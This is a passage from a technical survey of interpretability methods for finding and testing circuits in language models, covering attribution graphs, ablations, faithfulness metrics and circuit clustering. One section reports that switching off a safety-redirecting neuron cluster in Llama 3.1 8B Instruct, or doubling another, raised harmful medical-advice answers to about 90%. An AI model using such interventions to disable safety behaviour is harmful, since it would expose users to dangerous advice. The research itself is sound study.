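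Results for two other questions help to separate what the class shares from what belongs to one prompt. With "capital city first token" off, the top answer was the state's name on all three questions, although the model already leaned towards the state's name on the Georgia question. Switching off the state clusters had less consistent effects. Switching off "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89%, only about five points below its level with most other clusters off. The model may rely less on that step for California, or the cluster may be missing some of the neurons involved. ADAG produced separate clusters for Texas, California and Georgia rather than a single cluster for "the state", as expected from the similarity formula.

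### A case of harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. Earlier research had produced 150 variants of the prompt, which led to harmful answers between 0% and 88.5% of the time. The researchers traced all of them, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, and tested the clusters on the original prompt by switching them off or doubling their activations. They generated 50 answers for each setting.

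Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. (The earlier research, which used a different judge, reported 5.5%.) Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled as redirecting the user towards safety raised the figure to 88%, though 21% of the answers were then incoherent. Doubling the activations of a cluster of 23 neurons that responds to the user's phrasing raised it to 90%, and switching that cluster off lowered it to 12%. Across the variants, higher attribution to the first cluster correlated with fewer harmful answers and higher attribution to the second with more, which is consistent with the interventions.

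The correlations and the interventions disagree for other clusters. One cluster was labelled "medication safety deflection", and variants with more attribution to it tended to produce fewer harmful answers. Yet switching it off eliminated harmful answers on the original prompt. Switching off another, labelled as framing unsafe advice, doubled the rate of harmful answers to 56%. An auditor who relied on the labels would have predicted the opposite of both effects. The two successful clusters are useful leads, but the interventions were run on only one of the 150 variants.

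### Grouping features by their descriptions

A much simpler approach is to give a language model a description of every feature in a graph and ask it to group the features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) did this with GPT-5 mini on graphs from Gemma 2 2B. It cost 3–6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585.

The automatic groups were compared with human-made ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model correctly picked the group's one member from ten features 81% of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test favours the automatic groups because the pipeline formed them from descriptions. When the task was to pick out text that activates a group's features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

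Their result on 100 capital-city questions is more useful for studying a class. The pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found such features in two, so 99 of the 100 graphs contain this step, even though the state or country varies. Counting roles instead of individual features recovers this step, which a consensus circuit would lose. Changing the groups' activations also had the expected effects on the probability of the right answer.

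However, the researchers knew which role to look for, and the pipeline doesn't use each feature's layer, position or connections. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. More generally, Friedman and Song caution that generated descriptions of features have sometimes failed to predict the effects of intervening on those features.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they behave on a few extra prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature is most active on each probe, and fixed rules then assign it one of four roles:

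- A dictionary feature peaks on the same word nearly every time, such as "Texas".
- A concept feature peaks on several related words.
- A relationship feature is active across much of the text, without a clear peak.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words just before a particular word, and sits in layer 7 or later.

One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the probes help. It was active on "is" in the original prompt, so it could have been a detector for that word. On the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", often just before "capital", which suggests that it promotes "capital". Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and a researcher can trace every assignment back to a rule.

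To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the groups for Indiana on a question about Fort Wayne and amplified the groups for Minnesota, and the model began to answer "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis". They compared this with random features, matched for number and layer:

| Task | Pairs | Swaps with labelled groups | Swaps with random features |
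|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

On state capitals, choosing the most influential features regardless of their labels gave only 4.2%, so the grouping helps beyond just selecting influential features. When the target was always Austin, the automatic and human groups did about equally well, succeeding for 40 and 38 of 49 states, respectively.

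These success rates are higher than a single fixed intervention would achieve, because a swap counted if it worked with any combination of the city, state and capital groups, at any of the strengths the researchers tried. The random features got a similar search, so the comparison is fair. In three of the four tasks, the random features also suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, much weaker than producing a specific new answer.

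The method suits classes in which every prompt has the same parts. The researchers could line up 50 graphs because each had a city, a state and a capital. All four tasks have this two-step structure, and all the tests used English prompts and one small model. The researchers tuned the rules by hand on pilot circuits and didn't measure how much the results depend on the thresholds. They report that their list of English function words doesn't transfer well to French.

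### Counting small wiring patterns

Network motif analysis describes a network by counting small patterns of connections, without using labels. Biologists developed it to study gene regulation. One such pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B. In the Dallas graph, for example, "Dallas" can contribute to "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

A raw count means little, because a dense graph contains many of every pattern. The analyst therefore rewires the graph at random many times, keeping the number of edges at each node and the forward direction of the edges, and computes

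Z = (observed count − mean random count) / standard deviation of random counts

If the real graph has 500 feedforward loops and the random graphs have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 20, Z is 10. Z tends to grow with graph size, so the values need to be adjusted before comparing graphs, for example by scaling each graph's vector of Z values to the same length.

Counting three-node patterns doesn't require matching features, so it can compare graphs from different tasks or even different models. Informal counts on public attribution graphs suggest that feedforward loops are unusually common whatever the task, and that tasks differ mainly in how common they are. Some of that similarity is unavoidable. Only four of the 13 ways to connect three nodes with directed edges can occur in an attribution graph, because the other nine need a cycle or a two-way connection. The residual stream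 also gives most features a direct route past the layers in between, which makes feedforward loops easy to form.

An unusual profile could help a researcher choose which of a thousand graphs to read first. The researcher can learn much less from two graphs having similar profiles, because a graph for a capital-city question and a graph for a refusal can have nearly the same mix of patterns without sharing any features.

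## Testing whether the circuit causes the behaviour

A combined graph is still a hypothesis about how the model works, even when every group of nodes has a sensible label. Attribution scores are estimates, and counting how often a node appears shows only how often it scored highly. To find out whether a circuit produces a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on the model. They look for four properties:

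- Sufficiency means that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. The test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains.
- Necessity means that the model needs the circuit. The test is to ablate the circuit and see whether this does more damage than ablating a comparable random set.
- Consistency means that the model relies on mostly the same nodes across the input class. The test is to measure how much of each per-prompt circuit the class-level circuit covers.
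- Specificity means that the circuit matters more for this behaviour than circuits for other behaviours do. The test is to ablate each of them and compare the damage.

A circuit can have some of these properties without the others. If a model has two interchangeable routes to the answer "Mary", either route is sufficient, but neither is necessary. An early MLP block may be necessary for almost everything a model does, but it can't complete an IOI sentence alone. Consistency can't show causation by itself because it is a count and doesn't involve intervening on the model.

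### Measuring sufficiency

Mueller and colleagues measure sufficiency with this formula for faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen output, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 when every activation comes from the corrupted prompt. If the circuit alone reaches 1.5, its faithfulness is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so it recovers three quarters of the gap. In their original IOI study, Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 for the same circuit. The two formulas agree when the fully ablated model gives both names the same logit, because m(∅) is then zero.

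A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, so a higher score is not better. A circuit with a logit difference of 4 would score 1.17, perhaps because it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. Other studies, including *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measure faithfulness as a distance from the full model's output, so lower values are better.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and 2 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.5 and 1 on another. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.5 / 2.25, or 67%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (50% + 200%) / 2, or 125%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI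 circuit. Either average can hide large differences between prompts.

### Choosing the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They ablated nodes outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and they specified the token positions where each node belonged to the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Scores fell when they used values from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, or when they ignored token positions. Averaging over more sentences raised the scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%.

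The choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so they know exactly how each model works. One model computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An edge from the input to one of its attention heads matters only because it carries each token's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt doesn't hurt the model's performance. Setting the value to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching from a corrupted prompt.

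In an earlier comparison, Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit but searched with methods based on corrupted prompts, so those methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, and scored edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name. A report of a faithfulness score should therefore state the ablation method.

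A researcher can patch in either direction, by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside the circuit, or by running the corrupted prompt and restoring the circuit's clean activations. Restoring activations is a weaker test of sufficiency, because nodes outside the circuit can receive the restored outputs and pass clean information along. Corrupting everything outside the circuit forces the clean information through the circuit's own edges.

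Even a simple ablation can be coded incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. The program instead zeroed part of the attention block's output after the model had mixed the heads, which removed a bit of every head. Huang compared this with zeroing each head before the mixing step, using a task of repeating a list of words. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects of the two interventions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

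### Keeping edges or keeping nodes

An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges and ablates all others. A node-level test keeps every edge that leaves a selected node. The MIB benchmark treats nodes this way, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

A node-level test can leave many more connections intact than the circuit contains. Suppose a circuit has 25 edges among 20 nodes, each at a different depth in the model. There are 190 possible forward connections between those nodes, and the test leaves all of them intact. If the circuit passes, the result supports the claim that these 20 nodes are enough. It doesn't show that information travels along those 25 edges, so a poor choice of edges can look good.

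However, keeping more edges doesn't always raise the score. Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it at the level of nodes, which keeps extra edges. When Miller and colleagues tested only the circuit's edges, the score went up, and with specific token positions the median was well over 100%. Some of the extra edges presumably work against the right answer. A score far above 100% counts against the circuit as a description of the model, and the node-level test didn't reveal this problem. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edge circuits with edge ablations.

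### Necessity and random controls

Ablating any large set of nodes is likely to damage a model, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a particular set matters. Li and Subramani therefore define necessity as

necessity = (accuracy after ablating a random set − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / normal accuracy

Suppose normal accuracy is 90%, removing a random set of nodes lowers it to 75%, and removing the circuit lowers it to 30%. Necessity is then (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Without the random control, a researcher would attribute the whole 60-point drop to the circuit, although removing the same number of other nodes lowers accuracy by 15 points.

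The random set should also have the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a random set of 20 nodes would include only about two MLP blocks on average. If the circuit had ten, ablating it might do more damage just because an MLP block usually does more than a single attention head does. Li and Subramani draw their random set from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit.

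The layers that the ablated heads come from can matter in the same way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a test in which ablating five selected heads lowered a model's score by 80.5 percentage points, while ablating matched random heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. The selected heads were concentrated in the first layer, where removing any five heads is destructive. A control drawn from all layers would probably have made the selected heads look far more important than they are.

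Researchers can match on other properties too. In a model that takes both images and text, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares the selected heads with random heads from the same layers, and with random heads that also pay a similar amount of attention to the image. In seven of eight cases, the selected heads were more necessary than all 20 random sets of each kind.

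One random set is not enough as a control. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Pythia 1B normally scored 4.05% on one measure. The first random control raised the score to 36.05%, but the average score across eight more was 8.02%. The number of random sets also limits the strength of the evidence. With B sets, the smallest p-value a researcher can report is 1 / (B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.001 for 1,000.

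Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads that mattered most for repeating words, then tested them on another 100. Ablating each head alone lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 comparison sets of either kind lowered it as much as the selected heads did, which is solid evidence that the selected heads matter.

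The evidence that these heads matter for repeating words in particular is much weaker. When Huang subtracted each head's effect on an arithmetic task, the advantage over random heads was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078). The evidence was even weaker in a larger run with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Tests of sufficiency also need a control. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) test whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They build each random circuit from paths that run from the input to the output. With 100 random circuits, the circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% significance level. The IOI circuit is more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so its score is not due to chance.

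Passing this kind of test doesn't make a circuit a complete account. Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random prompt.
- After researchers remove the circuit, the model's remaining performance should be unrelated to its original performance.
- Every edge should matter more than an edge on a randomly added path.

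Two circuits from compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text in a small model passed the tests for removal and for unnecessary edges. The IOI circuit and the circuit for continuing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the first of these and about half from the second with little effect on faithfulness.

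In the tests of necessity, ablating the whole model with values from corrupted prompts surprisingly changed its behaviour on the IOI task less than ablating the IOI circuit alone. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, particularly when researchers patch from corrupted prompts.

### Li and Subramani's test of consistency and specificity

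Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, MIB's synthetic questions about coloured objects, and the easy and hard school science questions. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each task, they found circuits on 1,000 prompts and tested them on another 200.

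They scored nodes with EAP-IG and RelP. In one version of the experiment, the nodes were components (attention heads and MLP blocks), and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. In the other version, the nodes were individual neurons, and each model had between about 229,000 and 350,000. At the main setting, each per-prompt circuit contained the top 10% of nodes, and the threshold for the consensus circuit was 50%.

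Their measure of consistency is reuse, the average share of a per-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

Reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here S is the consensus circuit, Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt *i*, and n is the number of prompts. In the five-edge example from the previous section, the consensus circuit at a 50% threshold contains edges A, B, C and D. It includes two of the three edges in the first prompt's circuit and all the edges in the other five circuits, so reuse is 94%.

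To test specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on that task. They then ablated the other five tasks' circuits and subtracted the average drop on the same task. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the others lowers it by 20 points on average, the specificity gap is 40 points.

| Measure at the main setting | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
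|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are very consistent across a task's prompts. Reuse would be close to zero if each per-prompt circuit were a random tenth of the nodes, because almost no node would appear in half of them. But component circuits are not very specific to their task, since ablating a task's own EAP-IG component circuit hurt that task only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are fairly specific but inconsistent. The neurons that recur across a task's prompts make up only about 4% of a typical per-prompt circuit.

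Necessity varied by task. It was low for Boolean logic with both kinds of node, partly because some models did little better than chance on that task even before ablation. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on that task.

The scoring method affected which components ended up in a circuit more than the task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

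Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task and that neurons are too fine to describe the whole task. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders, but only in Gemma 2 2B, and call this evidence preliminary. With EAP-IG, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with 91–100% on every task for components. The specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 nodes instead of 2,242, but they didn't combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani did not test cross-layer transcoders.

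They also followed a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, through training. Component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks, and then declined. High reuse is therefore not evidence that the circuit carries out the task.

### Other explanations for the results

Zero ablation can put a model in unusual states, which might explain the difference between components and neurons. Li and Subramani repeated their tests using averages over corrupted prompts instead of zeros. The specificity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points for EAP-IG component circuits and from 29.4 to 36.1 points for neuron circuits, so the difference doesn't depend on using zeros.

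The MLP blocks are a more serious concern. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG component circuits contain about 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, whatever the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit for a typical addition prompt contains all 28. Ablating almost any of these circuits removes most of the model's MLP computation, so we should expect widespread damage. Accuracy may also fall so low that it can't fall much further, which would leave the specificity gap near zero even if one circuit did more harm than another. Huang recommends log-probability because it can keep falling after accuracy has reached zero.

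The RelP results for Gemma 2 2B fit this explanation. Judging by the published circuit sizes, the RelP circuits contain only about 4 to 11 of the 26 MLP blocks, and their specificity gap is 13.1 points, compared with 0.4 for EAP-IG. In Llama 3.2 3B, the RelP circuits contain about 11 to 25 of the 28 MLP blocks, and the gap is 0.1 points. This is weak evidence at best, because the RelP component circuits in both models also have low necessity.

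The same problem affects the random control for necessity. A circuit with 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks leaves only four for a random set that is supposed to contain 22. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit leaves none. The random set can't exactly match the circuit, so the necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG component circuits may partly measure how important MLP blocks are in general.

Li and Subramani found that 17 components of Llama 3.2 3B belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token, and another attends to whatever the task requires, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. They suggest that models may develop general-purpose components that many tasks use, in which case the overlap reflects the model rather than a failure of the method. They also ablated only the components that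 one task's circuit had and another's lacked, using components found on every prompt. For most tasks, this did little to isolate the task. For addition, it removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a set of components can be fairly specific to one task.

Li and Subramani found that neurons were much less consistent than components at every cutoff they tried, from 1% to 30%. This helps answer a different objection to the claim that neurons are too fine, which is that the inconsistency may come from neurons that barely matter. With a 10% cutoff, each per-prompt circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains nearly 24,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that neuron circuits are sparse, so many of the 24,000 may contribute very little and vary from prompt to prompt by accident.

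A better objection is that reuse counts matching nodes, so it misses a shared method that uses different nodes on each prompt, as with the state capitals. The feature circuits for IOI may be another example. Ablating the 256 features in the consensus circuit left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The model could still be selecting the name the same way each time, using different features for different names. To test that, researchers would have to match features by their role before choosing which to ablate.

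## Checking whether one class hides several circuits

Anyone who reports a single class-level circuit assumes that the model handles every prompt in the class the same way. If it handles half of them one way and half another, a consensus circuit may describe neither half. Researchers look for such sub-classes by grouping similar per-prompt circuits. The grouping is fairly easy, but it is harder to tell whether two groups of circuits are two mechanisms, and research from 2026 offers evidence for both answers.

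### Clustering per-prompt circuits

The first step is to write each per-prompt circuit as a vector with one entry per edge. The entry can be 1 or 0, depending on whether the circuit contains the edge, or it can be the edge's attribution score. The second step is to measure the distance between every pair of vectors. For zeros and ones, the usual choice is

d(i, j) = 1 − |Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ| / |Cᵢ ∪ Cⱼ|

which is one minus the Jaccard index. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. Average-linkage clustering, for example, starts with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average. This produces a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height to get clusters.

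The result can depend on what the vectors contain. In the five-edge example, two of the three prompts in the first template have the same circuit (B, D and A). That circuit is at a distance of 0.5 from both the first prompt's circuit (E, B and D) and the second template's circuit (C, D and A). Because the distances are equal, the algorithm may start merging the two templates before it has grouped all of the first template's prompts together.

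Signed scores work better here. The first prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.35 to the rest of its template and −0.08 to the second template, and the other two prompts have a similarity of −0.23 to the second template. Taking absolute values first makes edge D look the same in both templates. This raises the −0.23 to 0.38, which is higher than the first prompt's 0.35 similarity to the rest of its own template.

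In *CIRCUIT INSIGHTS*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use another method to check whether a single feature responds to several unrelated things. For each input that activates the feature, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed. They record how many tokens back each head looked instead of its absolute position, so that they can compare inputs of different lengths. They drop any contributor that appears in less than a chosen share of the inputs, compute the Jaccard indices, and group the inputs with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance.

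The same method could be applied to the circuits for a task, but the filter could hide small sub-classes. If it drops everything that appears on fewer than 5% of prompts, it removes all the nodes that distinguish a sub-class making up 3% of the prompts.

The last step is to find what the prompts in a cluster share. This is much easier if every prompt is already labeled with its template, language, length and subtask, and with whether the model answered correctly. A cluster that consists almost entirely of one template is easy to interpret. Average linkage produces a tree even when the data have no natural groups, so the interpretation needs to be checked on new prompts. For example, if name order separates the clusters, the name order of a new prompt should predict which cluster its circuit is closest to.

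### How ACC++ traces a prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that explains why an attention head attended to a particular token, which attribution graphs leave out. Before normalisation, a head's attention score from a token *d* to an earlier token *s* is

A′(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s)

Here x(d) and x(s) are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate channels:

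A′(d, s) = Σₖ (x(d) · uₖ) × σₖ × (vₖ · x(s))

Channel *k* has a strength σₖ and two directions, uₖ and vₖ. It adds to the score when the vector at *d* points along uₖ and the vector at *s* points along vₖ.

Because x(d) is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, ACC++ can treat every pairing of a component with a channel as a candidate signal. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal raises the head's final attention weight on *s*. Attention weights are relative, so a signal that raises every token's attention score equally has no estimated effect. The method then removes signals one at a time, starting with the largest estimated effect, and recalculates the attention weight after each removal until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit. A second search does the same for signals at the earlier tokens.

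To build a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit, traces the signals behind the attention of any heads among them, and then moves to the heads that sent those signals. It needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompts or transcoders. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for its predecessor. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, and the researchers set the threshold by a rule of thumb.

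A language model writes a short description of each signal. The researchers count a signal as interpretable if a judge model rates the description as fitting the signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text. This test is fairly lenient, and 63% of signals pass it in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

### Name order, wording and language

The researchers traced IOI prompts in 15 wordings, each in both name orders, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They represented each circuit as a set of edges with their channels and clustered the circuits using average linkage.

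In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for prompts that name the recipient first, as the Mary and John sentence does, and one for prompts that name the recipient second. Wording made no clear difference. In Pythia 160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters, which grouped prompts by wording. The sub-classes of a task can therefore depend on the model, so strata that suit GPT-2 small may be wrong for Pythia.

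To see how the two clusters in GPT-2 small differed, the researchers compared the most typical circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the rest. Many heads received similar signals in both circuits. The main exception was head 9 in layer 9, which copies the recipient's name to the output. Its incoming signals in the two circuits had a negative cosine similarity.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and the match leads the copying head to attend to "Kelly". This can't work when the recipient comes first, because the second name is then the giver's. The signals for those prompts have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element. A consensus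 circuit made of attention heads would include the copying head for both name orders, so it would not show this difference.

A comparison across languages gave a similar result. The researchers translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced the circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same heads for a prompt and its translations, but not always the same signals. The circuits clustered first by name order and then, within each name order, by language. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others.

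The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with standard measures of how far apart the languages are in syntax (r = 0.83) and ancestry (r = 0.88). For Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them. A test that shuffles the language labels has 24 possible arrangements, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or 0.042. The researchers describe the correlation as suggestive.

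### Separate circuits for separate templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from similar experiments. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt using a variant of EAP-IG. To compare the prompts, they ranked all the model's edges by absolute score for each one and plotted the rankings with UMAP, which draws a two-dimensional map with similar items close together. They also computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits, at a size where faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1.

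For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed by template for IOI and for the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". People can phrase a task in endless ways, so researchers can't trace every template, and steering a circuit found on some templates may fail on others. In one such case, they patched a model with a circuit taken from a different prompt. This should have made plural verbs more likely, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

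The argument has a gap, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. The 30 combinations of wording and name order in the IOI experiment gave only two clusters in GPT-2 small. Researchers can also estimate how much they have yet to see. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt belongs to a new cluster is

number of clusters with exactly one prompt / number of prompts

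If clustering 500 random prompts produces five clusters with a single prompt each, the chance that a new prompt falls outside the known clusters is about 1%. An auditor could then usefully claim that the known circuits cover about 99% of the class, though not that they cover all of it. The estimate requires a random sample of the class, so it doesn't apply to a dozen templates that a researcher happened to write.

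Wu and colleagues also suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition. This wouldn't help an auditor predict how a model will handle a new prompt, because there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

Wu and colleagues tested one possible remedy, which is to train a model to keep most of its weights at zero. Earlier research had found that this makes the model's task circuits smaller. The researchers wanted to know whether the circuits shrink because the model merges the circuits for different templates. They examined sparse models trained on code, using one task with single and double quotation marks and another with "else" and "elif".

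The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between the two tasks rose by a comparable amount. A model with few weights may have to use the same parts for many purposes. Without the comparison between tasks, the rising overlap between templates would have looked like evidence that their circuits were merging.

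### Circuits that differ but work interchangeably

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the main evidence on the other side. The researchers kept the task and prompt structure fixed and varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

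Comparing the edges suggests that the models treat rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were bigger. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so circuits from two samples of equally common words differed almost as much as circuits from different bands.

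The researchers then tested what the differing edges do. They started with the universal core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions, and added the edges that appeared in only one. They measured how much this raised accuracy on the condition the extra edges came from and on the other four:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, for an efficiency of 97%. The other models had efficiencies of 81% to 96%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The extra edges therefore help, but about as much for common words as for rare ones.

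The core shared by all five conditions is far from a complete circuit. In the largest model, it kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model except the smallest, whose low accuracy made the estimate unstable. The core is probably incomplete because some routes are interchangeable. A small change in wording can change which of them ACDC keeps, and the core excludes any route that ACDC did not keep in all five conditions.

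Evaluating nodes instead of edges would have hidden this. Under a node-level test, the core's accuracy was 22 points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, which made an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

### Could the tests have found a real difference?

A finding of no difference means little unless the same tests can detect a difference when there is one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but left the memorised answers intact, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. So before looking for circuits, the researchers had confirmed that these six models used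 two routes.

The tests gave very different results on those six models. The Jaccard index averaged 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule and 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. Transfer efficiency was about zero. The tests can therefore find separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

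The tests could also have detected fairly small differences. Depending on the model, the copying experiment had an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, if one existed.

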